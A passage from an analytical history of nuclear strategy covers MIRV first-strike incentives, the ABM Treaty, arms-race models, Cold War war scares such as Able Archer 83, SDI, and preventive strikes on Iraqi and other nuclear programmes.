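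If every missile carries three warheads, the attacker can aim two at each silo by firing 667 missiles, leaving 333 in reserve. Each silo has a 0.09 probability (0.3 × 0.3) of surviving both warheads, so the defender keeps about 90 missiles.

| Warheads per missile | Missiles fired | Attacker's missiles left | Defender's missiles left |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1,000 | 0 | 300 |
| Three | 667 | 333 | about 90 |

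The forces are equal in both cases, but with MIRVs, whichever side fires first ends up with nearly four times as many missiles as the other. Each side therefore has a reason to fire early in a crisis, and knows that its rival does too. The American government later accepted this argument. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Rise and Semi-Fall of MIRV* (2010) reports that it decided to return Minuteman III to one warhead per missile to reduce either side's incentive to strike first.

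The example makes the attack look easier than it would be. It assumes that warheads fail independently, but a shared guidance fault could make most of them miss. The first warhead's explosion might also destroy the second on its way to the same silo, and the defender might launch its missiles before the warheads arrived. Above all, the example leaves out submarines and bombers. McNamara estimated in *Mutual Deterrence* (1967), the published text of his speech, that 400 one-megaton weapons would destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. The United States had 656 missiles in submarines, most of them at sea at any time. An attacker that destroyed 910 silos would still face retaliation on that scale.

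Missile defence could change this. If the defender's 90 surviving missiles carry 270 warheads and the attacker can stop nine in ten, only 27 get through. A defence that would be hopeless against a full attack might cope with a weak and disorganised reply. McNamara considered the combination of accurate Soviet MIRVs and an extensive Soviet ABM system the most severe threat he had to plan for. In his worst case, the Soviets would have six warheads on each of 50 of their largest missiles in fiscal year 1971 and on each of 200 by 1974, and would also make their smaller missiles more accurate. This case was deliberately worse than the intelligence agencies expected. The table shows how many of the 1,000 Minuteman missiles would survive a surprise attack.

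| Fiscal year | 1970 | 1971 | 1972 | 1973 | 1974 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No American missile defence | 710 | 340 | 205 | 120 | 90 |
| Light Nike-X defence | 710 | 340 | 370 | 300 | 280 |

McNamara could not count on more than two years between the first signs of a Soviet MIRV programme and the start of deployment. A light Nike-X system begun in January 1967 would not start operating until July 1971, so this countermeasure would take more than twice the warning time to field. He asked Johnson to approve the light system and to seek talks with Moscow on limiting missile defences.

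### Why the 1972 agreements limited defences and left MIRVs free

President Nixon redirected the American system, now called Safeguard, towards protecting Minuteman silos in 1969. Arms limitation talks began that November. The ABM Treaty of May 1972 banned nationwide missile defences and allowed each side two sites with up to 100 interceptors each, which a protocol cut to one site in 1974. An interim agreement signed with the treaty froze the number of missile launchers for five years but did not limit the warheads on each missile. The ABM Treaty outlasted Ronald Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative and ended when the United States withdrew in 2002.

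Missile defences were much easier to monitor than multiple warheads. A nationwide ABM system needs very large radars, which take years to build and which satellites can photograph at every stage. Satellite photographs could not show how many warheads were under a missile's nose cone, and the Minuteman III fitted in the same kind of silo as the missile it replaced. Inspectors would have had to visit the silos to count the warheads.

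In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that an agreement holds only if each side can detect cheating before it becomes dangerous, but that the necessary monitoring may also show a rival how to attack. States therefore reach agreements mainly where they can check compliance without exposing much else. An inspector who opened Soviet missiles might have learned how strong the silos were and how quickly crews could fire, information useful for planning a counterforce attack. Satellite photographs of radar sites added little to that danger.

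Verification concerns only partly explain the lack of a MIRV ban, because the two governments could have banned flight tests, and McNamara had expected to detect Soviet tests about two years before the weapon was ready. The analyst Michael Krepon concludes in *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (Arms Control Wonk, 2016) that these concerns played a part but were "hardly decisive". He argues that domestic politics also contributed without being decisive, since Nixon was willing to offend hawks over China and nationwide missile defence.

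The American lead was probably more important. The United States began testing MIRVs in 1968, before the talks opened, and the Soviets had tested nothing comparable. In 1970 the Americans proposed a ban on testing and deployment with on-site inspection, which Moscow was certain to refuse and which would have kept the Soviets permanently behind. The Soviets proposed a ban on production and deployment but not testing, which would have let them catch up without the Americans moving further ahead. *The Origin of MIRV* quotes the physicist Richard Garwin, who recalled officials arguing that the Soviets would not give up MIRVs when only the United States had tested them.

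But the United States was also ahead in missile defence, and gave up most of that lead. In *Understanding the Arms Race*, Gray (1982) put the Soviets close to a decade behind and argued that the treaty served them well by closing off that competition. McNamara's figures may explain why the Americans agreed. A lead in city defence was worth little if the Soviets could offset it at similar cost by building missiles, while a lead in MIRVs let the United States cover many more targets without building more silos.

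Washington expected to stay ahead in MIRVs, although in 1970 the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, thought the Soviets could have their first by mid-1971. The Soviets deployed them on land in about 1975 and in submarines in 1978, so the American lead lasted about five years on land and seven at sea. They then put eight to ten warheads on some of their largest missiles, the SS-18s. As a direct result of MIRVs being left unlimited, American officials began to fear that the early 1980s would bring a "window of vulnerability", when the Soviets would be able to destroy Minuteman missiles in their silos. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, found that the United States had seriously overestimated the Soviet missiles and that the window never existed.

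### Fearon's model of arming

The model in *Arming and Arms Races* (Fearon, 2011) centres on the time a rival needs to break out of an agreement. In each period, two equal states decide whether to build one more unit of arms, and then whether to attack. Arms accumulate, and an attack succeeds if the attacker has at least *m* times as many as the defender. If the states are patient and value conquest enough compared with the cost of building, both arm until neither could win by building one more unit while the other built none. They reach this point when each has the smallest whole number of units greater than 1/(*m* − 1).

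If *m*, the ratio of arms an attacker needs, is three to one, each state stops at one unit, because a sudden second unit gives a ratio of only two to one. If *m* is 1.5, each stops at three units, and if *m* is 1.1, at eleven. If *m* falls to 1, they never stop building, though neither attacks. Poor monitoring also raises the stable level. If a state can secretly build twice as much before its rival responds, both need twice as many arms to feel safe. If reaching the stable level would cost too much, they may prefer to fight at the start.

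This helps explain why a low limit on missile defences could last. Breaking out of it would have taken years of visible construction, which gave the other side time to add missiles. A state that had tested MIRVs could break out more quickly with them, because it could put new missiles in existing silos. MIRVs also made attack easier. In the silo example, 667 missiles destroy 910, which corresponds to an *m* below 1. As in the earlier missile model, no equal build-up of silo-based missiles is safe when *m* is below 1.

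Fearon's model fits the arms build-up better than it fits a decision to start a nuclear war, because an attacker's success in the model depends on the ratio of arms, while nuclear deterrence depends on how many weapons survive an attack.

### Whether the two sides were really reacting to each other

By the 1970s many American critics of the arms race had gone further than McNamara. They argued that Washington regularly exaggerated Soviet plans, built too much in response and so drove the Soviets to build more. In *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?*, Wohlstetter (1974) tested the first claim. He collected 51 long-term predictions of Soviet missile and bomber numbers that defence secretaries had made in their annual statements from 1962 onwards, and compared them with what the Soviets had deployed by the dates the predictions covered.

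The true number was above the middle of the predicted range in 49 cases and above the top in 42. The Soviets added three times as many intercontinental missiles as the middle of the range implied. Wohlstetter suggested that officials had overcorrected after the missile gap and assumed that the Soviets, like many American strategists, would be content with a small force for retaliation.

He also denied that the United States was racing. Adjusted for inflation, its spending on strategic forces fell from over $19 billion in the peak years around 1960 to $6.77 billion in 1974, while Soviet spending rose. He rejected the idea that an exaggerated threat must produce a larger response. McNamara had refused to build a heavy ABM system precisely because he expected the Soviets to overwhelm it.

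Halperin and Stone replied that Wohlstetter had counted only missiles and bombers. Over the same period, they said, Washington had overestimated Soviet missile defences, Soviet MIRVs and accuracy, and Chinese long-range missiles, and had used those forecasts to justify its own MIRVs and ABM system. They described a pattern in which the United States was slow to believe that the Soviets could invent a weapon, then too quick to expect mass production, and finally surprised at how long production went on. Wohlstetter's count does refute, for numbers of missiles and bombers, a writer's claim in The New York Review of Books that Soviet threats had rarely exceeded the official worst case.

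Wohlstetter refuted the idea that American officials always overestimated the Soviets, but Halperin and Stone had the stronger evidence on new technologies, which matter most to the action-reaction account. The American MIRV programme did not depend on how many missiles the Soviets had, and its public justification was a Soviet missile defence that barely existed.

Other critics doubted that this justification was the real reason. Greenwood (1977), in *Making the MIRV*, traced the programme to various causes inside and outside the government. *The Origin of MIRV*, which draws on his research, quotes testimony from the Pentagon's research director, John Foster, that the idea arose in 1961–62, when planners found that they had more targets than Minuteman missiles. Laird told senators that funding had begun before the United States knew about Galosh. The Joint Chiefs at first preferred a single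 large warhead, and civilian officials had to persuade them of the advantages of several. McNamara used MIRVs to argue that missile defence was futile and to resist military demands for more missiles, since MIRVs let him cover more targets with the same number of missiles.

The navy, by contrast, began designing a successor to Polaris late in 1963 specifically to get through the defences of Soviet cities. A year later the Pentagon told it to add MIRVs, partly to threaten hardened military targets. Fear of Soviet defences was therefore one of several motives from early on, and supporters could stress whichever suited their audience. Krepon, in *Why MIRV?*, counts five main arguments for the weapon in the congressional debates and notes that they shifted over time.

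York thought these motives hardly mattered. In his study of MIRV, he argued that so many separate lines of research had led to the weapon that no administrative decision could have stopped it. *The Origin of MIRV* objects that this argument fails to distinguish developing a weapon from deploying it. The Soviets released a second vehicle from an orbiting satellite on early flights to Venus, which required similar technology, but did not build MIRVs at that time. The United States also cancelled many weapons after spending heavily on them, including a nuclear-powered aircraft and the B-70 bomber.

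Gray doubted that the Soviets reacted closely to individual American weapons either. Their forces followed five-year plans and a long-standing aim of being able to destroy enemy missiles. He thought they responded to the general level of American effort, and to particular weapons only in their detailed tactics. Consistent with this, they improved the accuracy of their MIRVs so quickly that the research must have started well before the first deployment. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021) criticised the belief that modernising American nuclear forces will set off a new arms race.

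The ABM Treaty provides the best test of whether the United States wanted MIRVs only as a hedge against Soviet defences. If so, it could have stopped deploying them in 1972, when the Soviets agreed not to build a nationwide system. Garwin recalled that the United States never seriously considered stopping. It went on to put MIRVs on 550 of its 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The expected Soviet defence helped the programme win approval, but by 1972 the military valued the extra warheads for the targets they could cover.

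## Soviet fears of a disarming strike, 1975–1987

By the late 1970s each superpower suspected the other of planning to win a nuclear war by striking first. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* reports that Team B, an outside panel that reviewed American intelligence in 1976, influenced official estimates that Moscow aimed to "fight, survive, and win" such a war. Soviet commanders had drawn a similar conclusion about the United States from its missile deployments, according to the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*.

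The Soviets had better grounds for fearing a disarming strike than the Americans, whose fear rested on inflated estimates of Soviet missiles. The United States was becoming much better at finding and destroying the weapons the Soviets would need to retaliate, and it kept most of this advantage secret.

### Tracking submarines

Long and Green (2015) argue in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* that American intelligence came much closer than most civilian strategists of the time realised to finding submarines and mobile missiles reliably enough for a first strike to destroy them. These strategists believed that an attacker could not do this.

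The navy's methods relied on the way sound travels through the sea. Sound travels fast in the warm water near the surface, slows as the water gets colder, and speeds up again at greater depths as the pressure grows. Sound waves bend towards the slow layer in between and can travel along it for hundreds of miles. The United States listened to this layer through SOSUS, a network of underwater microphones. Early Soviet submarine missiles had a short range, so the submarines carrying them had to enter the Atlantic through the gap between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom. SOSUS showed American submarines and aircraft roughly where to search, and an American submarine could then follow a Soviet one, sometimes for its whole patrol. In 1970 alone, American submarines collided at least three times with the vessels they were following.

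In the 1970s the Soviets introduced Delta-class submarines, whose longer-range missiles could reach the United States from waters close to home. They kept these submarines in "bastions", which the rest of the fleet could defend and where the sea was too shallow for SOSUS to detect them at long range. This made the peacetime balance more stable, because the Americans could no longer count on detecting each submarine as it crossed into the Atlantic.

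The United States then built ships that towed long, sensitive sonar arrays and developed sensors that it could lay near the bastions at short notice. It also reportedly tapped Soviet naval cables in the Barents Sea and the Sea of Okhotsk. Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s, said that the navy could identify Soviet submarines by hull number and knew which were in port or at sea. He was confident that it could do "something quite serious" to the missile submarines at very short notice.

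Bastions offered less protection once a war had begun. The American Maritime Strategy of the 1980s explicitly targeted Soviet missile submarines to put pressure on the Kremlin in a crisis or early in a global war, as Ford and Rosenberg (2005) report in *The Naval Intelligence Underpinnings of Reagan's Maritime Strategy*. Under this plan, the US Navy would have sunk submarines carrying nuclear missiles while the fighting was still conventional. Each loss would have given Soviet leaders a stronger reason to use the missiles they had left.

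### Mobile missiles, accuracy and command

The Soviets also began to deploy mobile intercontinental missiles, the SS-25 by road from 1985 and the SS-24 by rail. In July 1985 a US presidential directive ordered an urgent programme for attacking such targets. According to an official history of the National Security Agency, the aim was to be able to destroy at least 50 to 75 per cent of the mobile force. Even destroying 75 per cent would have left a quarter of the missiles, so the programme might have limited Soviet retaliation but could not have ruled it out.

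Long and Green explain how the search could have worked. An SS-25 weighed more than 100 tons, so it could use only certain roads. It travelled with a command vehicle, a fuel tanker and guards, who had to communicate. Satellites could locate a radio transmitter only to within several kilometres, but analysts who decoded a unit's position reports over a long period could learn which launch sites it used. The United States would then have had to cover a fairly large area with nuclear warheads before the missile moved on. A 1988 air force analysis found that new procedures could cut the time needed to retarget ten Minuteman missiles to just under 12 minutes.

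How well the search worked is still secret. Censors blacked out two pages on it in the agency's history, and when the Cold War ended, the United States cancelled a stealthy drone for following the missiles. Ross (2015), in *Article Review 41*, expected critics to object to Long and Green's frequent use of words such as "likely" and "suggestive". That objection is much stronger for mobile missiles than for submarines, where commanders' testimony and a record of collisions support the argument. Long and Green take no position on whether an American first strike would have succeeded at any particular time.

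Soviet silos were becoming more vulnerable too. Halving a warhead's average miss distance improves its chance of destroying a silo about as much as making its explosion eight times as powerful. The United States was developing two very accurate missiles, the land-based MX and the submarine-launched Trident D-5. The D-5 would let it threaten silos from submarines that the Soviets had little hope of finding. According to *The War Scare That Wasn't* (Miles, 2020), Soviet officials took the accuracy of both missiles as evidence that the Americans planned to attack nuclear installations and command posts.

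The United States also looked for ways to cut Soviet leaders off from their weapons. One account that Long and Green cite describes a flaw in Soviet communications that would have let the United States block the high command's orders to its missiles, submarines and aircraft. The Soviets apparently fixed it, but the discovery led to a larger American programme to find more such flaws.

### What Moscow knew

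The Soviets learned about part of the American advantage through espionage. From the late 1960s until 1985, the American naval communications specialist John Walker and his spy ring sold them material for decoding the navy's messages. Long and Green cite the analyst Owen Coté, who infers from Soviet behaviour that Moscow, informed by the ring, took the threat to its bastions seriously. American civilian analysts, who had no access to the secret evidence, were extremely sceptical of that threat. Soviet leaders therefore probably understood the American advantage at sea better than most participants in the American public debate.

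Green and Long argued in a later article, *The MAD Who Wasn't There* (2017), that Soviet leaders doubted whether they could keep a secure second-strike capability indefinitely. The East European archives that Miles used record similar worries. Warsaw Pact analysts warned that the new American weapons would eventually lead to Western dominance, and according to one assessment, the United States was already close to military superiority.

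These analysts did not conclude that an attack was coming. In July 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB and later Soviet leader, told the head of the East German secret police that the Americans were preparing for war but not willing to start one. He thought they wanted superiority to "declare checkmate against us without starting a war".

A state that expects to fall behind may consider preventive war, but the Soviets had little reason to think it would work. A 1968 defence ministry study had found that Moscow could not win a nuclear war even by launching first. The more realistic danger was pre-emption in a crisis, if Soviet leaders thought they would lose their ability to retaliate by waiting.

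### Pershing II and the time to decide

A state can protect missiles in silos by launching on warning, firing them after sensors detect an attack but before the enemy's warheads land. A CIA report published by the National Security Archive (2025) found that the Soviets had adopted this doctrine, and described a strong Soviet bias towards pre-emption on a massive scale. Launch on warning discourages a disarming strike, because the attacker may hit only empty silos, but it makes false alarms much more dangerous.

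On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites reported a mass launch of American missiles. The satellites gave at most 25 minutes' warning. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, immediately judged the alarm to be false, and the General Staff accepted his decision. Miles argues that commanders who seriously expected an attack would have challenged him. The argument is persuasive about their state of mind in September 1983, but commanders might have been less sceptical of the same alarm during a crisis.

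In late 1983 the United States began deploying cruise missiles and Pershing II ballistic missiles in Western Europe. The general in charge of Soviet missile defences called the new weapons a "cocked pistol to Moscow's temple". The Strategist's *America's greatest intelligence failure?* gives the Pershing's flight time to Moscow as five to six minutes, though Miles treats its ability to reach the city as a Soviet claim. If the missile could reach Moscow, Soviet leaders would have had about a quarter of the warning they could expect of missiles launched from the United States. In that time officers would have had to confirm the attack, reach the leader, get a decision and send out the orders.

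The United States planned to deploy 108 Pershings, far too few to destroy the Soviet arsenal, but they were dangerous because a handful might kill the people who could order retaliation. The CIA report judged that the missiles gave the Soviets a further incentive to launch a massed strike if NATO seemed about to use nuclear weapons. The Soviets worked hard to ensure that Moscow's missile defences could intercept the Pershings.

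### Perimeter

The Soviets also prepared to retaliate even if their leaders were dead. The journalist David Hoffman describes their system, Perimeter, in *The Dead Hand* (2009). Perimeter went on duty in 1985. In a crisis, the leadership could activate it, giving a small crew in a deep bunker provisional authority to retaliate. If the crew lost contact with the leadership and sensors detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, the crew could launch rockets carrying radio transmitters instead of warheads. In flight, these rockets would transmit launch orders to the surviving missiles. Soviet designers also considered a fully automatic version, but the government did not adopt it.

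Perimeter probably made launching on warning less necessary. A leader who received an ambiguous alarm could wait, because his death would not prevent retaliation. But the Soviets kept the system secret, and it became public only in the early 1990s. An American planner who hoped to disable the Soviet arsenal by killing its leaders would not have known that the plan was likely to fail, so Perimeter did little to deter such an attack. It also gave a few officers the power to start a nuclear exchange if the sensors and communications gave them false information.

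### RYAN

In the early 1980s the KGB and its allies began an intelligence project to detect Western preparations for a surprise attack. It was called RYAN, after the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack. Its warning signs included unusually full government car parks, large blood drives, the mass slaughter of livestock and the closure of museums to evacuate their contents. Computers would combine the reports. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) describes a model with 40,000 weighted military, political and economic factors, which by 1984 put Soviet power at only 45 per cent of American power.

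Such a system could create the evidence it was supposed to find. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for the British, said that KGB stations had to report alarming information even if they did not believe it. Leaders in Moscow could then mistake many reports sent to meet this requirement for independent confirmation.

Miles doubts that RYAN had this effect in 1983, because it was still a research project. The KGB ran it from a research institute, and the Warsaw Pact services did not settle the final list of 292 indicators until 1986. A month before Able Archer, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence told the East Germans that "the central and fundamental decisions have yet to be taken". His East German counterpart, Markus Wolf, considered the project a "burdensome waste of time".

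### Able Archer 83

Able Archer was an annual NATO exercise in which headquarters practised the procedures for using nuclear weapons. The 1983 exercise ran from 7 to 11 November. In its scenario, Soviet forces attacked West Germany with chemical weapons, and NATO eventually replied with nuclear strikes. That year's exercise had several new features: NATO changed its message formats, took imaginary forces through successive stages of alert, and had some aircraft taxi out of their hangars with dummy warheads. In the larger series of exercises that preceded it, the United States had flown 19,000 soldiers to Europe under radio silence.

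The Soviet armed forces reacted more strongly than usual. They flew more than 36 intelligence missions and suspended all other flights from 4 to 10 November. They also moved nuclear weapons by helicopter from storage sites to the units that would use them. According to American signals intelligence, an alert in one air army included preparations for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. General Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the American air forces in Europe, saw signs of the alert and decided not to raise his own side's readiness.

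American intelligence at first saw little danger. An official estimate of May 1984 found that Soviet leaders did not perceive a genuine risk of imminent war. Perroots disagreed, and on retiring in January 1989 he circulated a memorandum asking what might have happened if the Americans had responded with a precautionary alert. (The State Department deleted the memorandum from its official history in 2025, and the National Security Archive republished it.)

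His complaint led the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers, to conduct a new review. The review drew on hundreds of documents and more than 75 interviews with American and British officials. In 1990 the board concluded that the United States might inadvertently have put its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". It believed that at least some Soviet forces had been preparing to pre-empt or counter a NATO attack under cover of the exercise, though it admitted that the depth of Soviet concern was hard to gauge. It called the 1984 estimate overconfident and said American analysts had made an "especially grave error" by assuming that the Soviets would share their certainty that the United States would not start a war.

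### Whether Moscow came close to striking

Miles argues that most accounts of a near-war depend on Gordievsky, who recalled an alarming telegram that no researcher has found. The East European documents suggest that Warsaw Pact intelligence knew what the exercise was. An East German report described the scenario in detail beforehand and explained that the escalation to nuclear war served the exercise and did not reflect NATO's view of the world. Rainer Rupp, an East German spy at NATO headquarters, reported no preparations for war. Soviet officers were also monitoring the circuits NATO would use to authorise a nuclear attack and believed they would recognise a real order.

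The Soviet leadership's behaviour also suggests that it did not believe Able Archer was cover for an attack. A pre-emptive strike would have required the Politburo's involvement. The Politburo had held an emergency meeting in September after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, but its first meeting after Able Archer dealt only with domestic business. Mikhail Gorbachev, then a member, said the exercise had never come to the Politburo's attention. Miles also notes that the Warsaw Pact ended its alert on 9 November, the day NATO's scenario moved to nuclear weapons. Leaders who suspected that the exercise concealed an attack would have been most worried then.

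Some Soviet evidence supports the board. In February 1984 a confidential General Staff journal complained that NATO's exercises had become hard to distinguish from real preparations for aggression. The KGB's archives and much other Russian material are still closed, and many of the officials who denied there had been a war scare did so years later.

Miles has the better case that Soviet leaders did not come close to ordering an attack, because nobody has produced evidence that they discussed one. The board has stronger evidence on the alerts in Central Europe and on how little Washington noticed. The Defense Intelligence Agency did not report the halt in Soviet flights until a week after it began, and during the exercise the president's daily intelligence briefings did not mention the Soviet response. If Perroots had ordered a matching alert, it would have created the reciprocal fear Schelling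 described, because Soviet commanders watching for a disguised attack would have seen American forces preparing for war.

Spies in the American navy gave Moscow reason to worry about its submarines, but Rupp's reports from Brussels were reassuring.

### The Strategic Defense Initiative

On 23 March 1983 Reagan announced a research programme to defend the United States against ballistic missiles. The programme, which became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) or "Star Wars", explored advanced technologies, including weapons in space. The Soviets feared SDI in combination with the MX and Trident D-5 missiles, because it would have to stop only the Soviet missiles that survived an American first strike. McNamara had similarly feared accurate Soviet MIRVs backed by a missile defence.

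In *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, Podvig (2017) reconstructs the Soviet response to SDI from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser on the defence industry. Soon after Reagan's speech, a commission under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov studied lasers and other directed-energy weapons and concluded that even prototypes were unlikely before about 2000. The Soviet defence industry nevertheless used SDI to win support for its own projects, many of which were much older than SDI. In July 1985 the government approved two large programmes for missile defence and space weapons, so that the technology would be ready by 1995 if it decided to deploy a system.

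One of them was Skif, a space-based laser for attacking satellites, which dated from 1976. The Soviets had no suitable laser, so they prepared to launch a mock-up with a targeting system. After Reagan and Gorbachev failed to agree on limits to SDI at their October 1986 summit in Reykjavik, Soviet leaders became more concerned that such tests would weaken their negotiating position, and they cancelled most of the experiments. The spacecraft failed to reach orbit in May 1987 because of a software error, and work on the project had stopped by September.

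By then the Soviets had decided it would be easier to defeat a missile defence than to build one. In July 1987 their Defence Council considered two programmes of countermeasures, which the government approved soon afterwards. Engineers proposed to shorten a missile's engine burn, when space weapons could most easily attack it, and to rotate the missile so that a laser could not heat one spot for long. They designed a version of the SS-18 with eight separate second stages, which would give the defence more targets early in the flight. Other projects would add decoys, manoeuvring warheads and interceptors to destroy SDI's satellites. Most used proven technology and were relatively cheap.

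The timing favoured the Soviets. If Velikhov's commission was right, the Soviets had about 17 years between Reagan's speech and the first prototypes, so they could build the countermeasures into their next generation of missiles, due around the mid-1990s, without a crash programme. An American defence, unlike better submarine tracking, would also have been hard to hide. The Soviets never deployed the missile countermeasures, because they had designed them as a precaution in case arms control failed or the United States left the ABM Treaty.

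Some writers credit SDI with forcing the Soviets to make concessions by threatening them with a technology race they could not afford. Gerold Yonas, the programme's first chief scientist, writes in *It's Laboratory or Goodbye* that he felt it had played some part in ending the Cold War. The best evidence for this view is that Gorbachev offered deep cuts in offensive weapons at Reykjavik and withdrew the offer when Reagan refused to limit SDI. Podvig's interpretation is that the Soviets already wanted the cuts but thought them unsafe while the United States was free to build defences, which would mean that SDI delayed an agreement.

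Later events support Podvig. In 1987 the Soviets dropped their demand for limits on SDI and signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which eliminated the Pershing II and the Soviet missiles of similar range. If pressure from SDI had been driving Soviet decisions, they should have kept trying to negotiate limits on it. Podvig also finds little sign that SDI strained the Soviet economy, since the most expensive projects had begun before it and most of the new ones never got past the planning stage. But his evidence comes mainly from one official's papers, and it cannot show how much a general fear of American technology influenced Gorbachev's wider reforms.

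The United States may have gained more from the negotiations that followed than from SDI itself. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) argues that, in the talks on long-range weapons, Washington used the concept of strategic stability to shift the nuclear balance in its favour. Both governments claimed to be pursuing stability but disagreed about which weapons threatened it. START I, the treaty they signed in 1991, largely reflected the American view.

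## Attacks on unfinished nuclear programmes: Iraq and Iran

The United States and the Soviet Union never attacked each other's nuclear programmes. But the United States and other states have attacked rivals that did not yet have nuclear weapons and so could not retaliate with them. Many of these were small preventive attacks on a reactor or an enrichment plant. In 2003 the United States went further and invaded Iraq, partly to end its nuclear programme, although Iraq no longer had one.

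### How often states have attacked

In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann found that states had targeted nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons more than a dozen times since 1941. His survey predates the 2025 attacks on Iran. The table groups the cases he describes.

| Date | Attacker | Target | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
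| 1942–44 | Britain and its allies | Heavy-water plant in German-occupied Norway | Second World War |
| September 1980 | Iran | Osirak reactor, Iraq | Iran–Iraq War |
| June 1981 | Israel | Osirak reactor, Iraq | Surprise raid |
| From March 1984 | Iraq | Bushehr power plant, Iran | Iran–Iraq War |
| 1991 | United States | Tuwaitha research centre and other sites, Iraq | Gulf War |
| January 1993 | United States | Zaafaraniyah enrichment plant, Iraq | Punishment for obstructing inspections |
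| December 1998 | United States and Britain | Plant with machine tools for centrifuges, Iraq | Campaign against Iraqi weapons programmes |
| September 2007 | Israel | Reactor at al Kibar, Syria | Surprise raid |

Governments also seriously considered attacks they did not carry out. The United States considered striking China in the early 1960s and North Korea in 1994. In the 1970s the Soviet Union asked for American help in attacking a South African enrichment plant. India considered bombing Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in 1982, 1984 and 1986–87, and abandoned one raid at the last minute after Indira Gandhi had approved it. Even a nuclear arsenal did not always rule out an attack. The Soviet Union contemplated one on Chinese nuclear facilities in 1969, and Iraq fired missiles at Israel's Dimona reactor in 1991 but missed.

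Fuhrmann finds that attacks are more likely when the two states have fought before and when the target is authoritarian. Israel did not attack Algeria's nuclear plants, for example, partly because the two countries had never fought a major war. Potential attackers also consider whether a raid would work and what consequences they would face. The expected military consequences helped to dissuade the United States from bombing China and North Korea, and India refrained from attacking Kahuta partly because it feared international condemnation.

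The claim that fear for Israel's reactor at Dimona helped push the country into the Six-Day War of 1967 is disputed. During the crisis before the war, Egypt had plans to destroy the reactor, possibly with Soviet help, and Egyptian aircraft flew over the site in May, but the plans were never carried out. Isabella Ginor and Gideon Remez go further in *Foxbats over Dimona* (2007), claiming that Moscow provoked the crisis to stop the Israeli nuclear programme. Most historians are unconvinced. Egypt had moved its army into Sinai and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping, and these steps can explain the war without Dimona. The Egyptian plans show that the reactor was a possible target, but not that it led either government to choose war.

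### Osirak, 1981

Osirak was a research reactor that France supplied to Iraq, and Israel feared that Saddam Hussein would use it to make plutonium for bombs. Iranian aircraft slightly damaged it in September 1980. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed it, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian.

Israeli officials expected Iraq to have a bomb by about the middle of the decade. The prime minister, Menachem Begin, said soon after the raid that Saddam would have produced "his three, four, five bombs". Israel attacked when it did because the reactor was close to starting up, and bombing it once it was running could have spread radioactive material over Baghdad. Israel's last acceptable chance to destroy the reactor therefore came years before Iraq could have finished a weapon.

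Israel knew where the reactor was and how far construction had got, but Iraq's plans for it were much harder to judge. France had supplied it for peaceful purposes only, and it was under the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites. Iraq would have found it difficult to make plutonium there without inspectors or French technicians noticing. Saddam may still have meant to expel them later, or to use the reactor to train scientists for a secret project.

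Using new Iraqi sources, the historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the raid led Iraq to start a secret nuclear weapons programme, but also forced it onto a slower and more difficult technical path. Iraq turned to enriching uranium, much of it at undeclared sites. Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who later defected, said that the effort grew from 400 people and $400 million to 7,000 people and $10 billion. His figures deserve caution because some of his claims about Iraq's later weapons proved badly wrong. But Braut-Hegghammer agrees that the programme grew, and concludes that Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability a decade after the raid.

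By the Gulf War of 1991, outsiders knew much less about Iraq's nuclear programme. American aircraft heavily damaged some nuclear plants during the war, but Fuhrmann notes that many bombs missed and that some facilities escaped partly because the United States did not know where they were or that they existed. After Iraq's defeat, UN inspectors found and dismantled most of what remained.

Defenders of the Israeli raid reply that without it, Iraq might have had plutonium bombs when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. That would have required Iraq to evade or expel the inspectors and the French for long enough to make the plutonium.

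### Why a state might attack a rival that is not arming

In *Known Unknowns* (International Organization, 2014), Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro base a theory of preventive war on a state's ability to hide its programme. They counted the shifts in power between major powers that exceeded 10 per cent in a single year, and attributed 111 to military investment and only 5 to economic and demographic change. A government decides whether to invest in its military, so a rival can try to deter it from doing so, whereas many earlier theories treated a shift in power as something that simply happens, as when one economy grows faster than another.

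In their model, the target first decides whether to invest in a weapon that would make it much stronger. The rival may or may not detect the investment, and then decides whether to attack before the weapon is ready. If detection is certain and the rival would gain by attacking, the target knows that investing would bring an attack, so it does not invest and the rival has no reason to go to war. If an attack would leave the rival worse off than the weapon would, the target can arm openly without being attacked.

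If the target can hide its investment, it may hope to finish the weapon before its rival finds out. The rival knows this, so it cannot treat a lack of evidence as proof that nothing is happening. In a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose that the rival would lose 10 if the target got the weapon and 2 by attacking, and that an attack always works. With no evidence either way, attacking is worthwhile if the rival puts the chance that the target is arming above 20 per cent.

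Neither side can settle on a fixed policy. If the target never armed, the rival would have no reason to attack, so the target would be tempted to arm. If the target armed often, the rival would always attack, and arming would be pointless. In equilibrium, the target arms just often enough that the rival, when it finds no evidence, puts the chance that the target is arming at 20 per cent, and the rival attacks some of the time. Four out of five attacks made without evidence therefore hit a target that is not arming.

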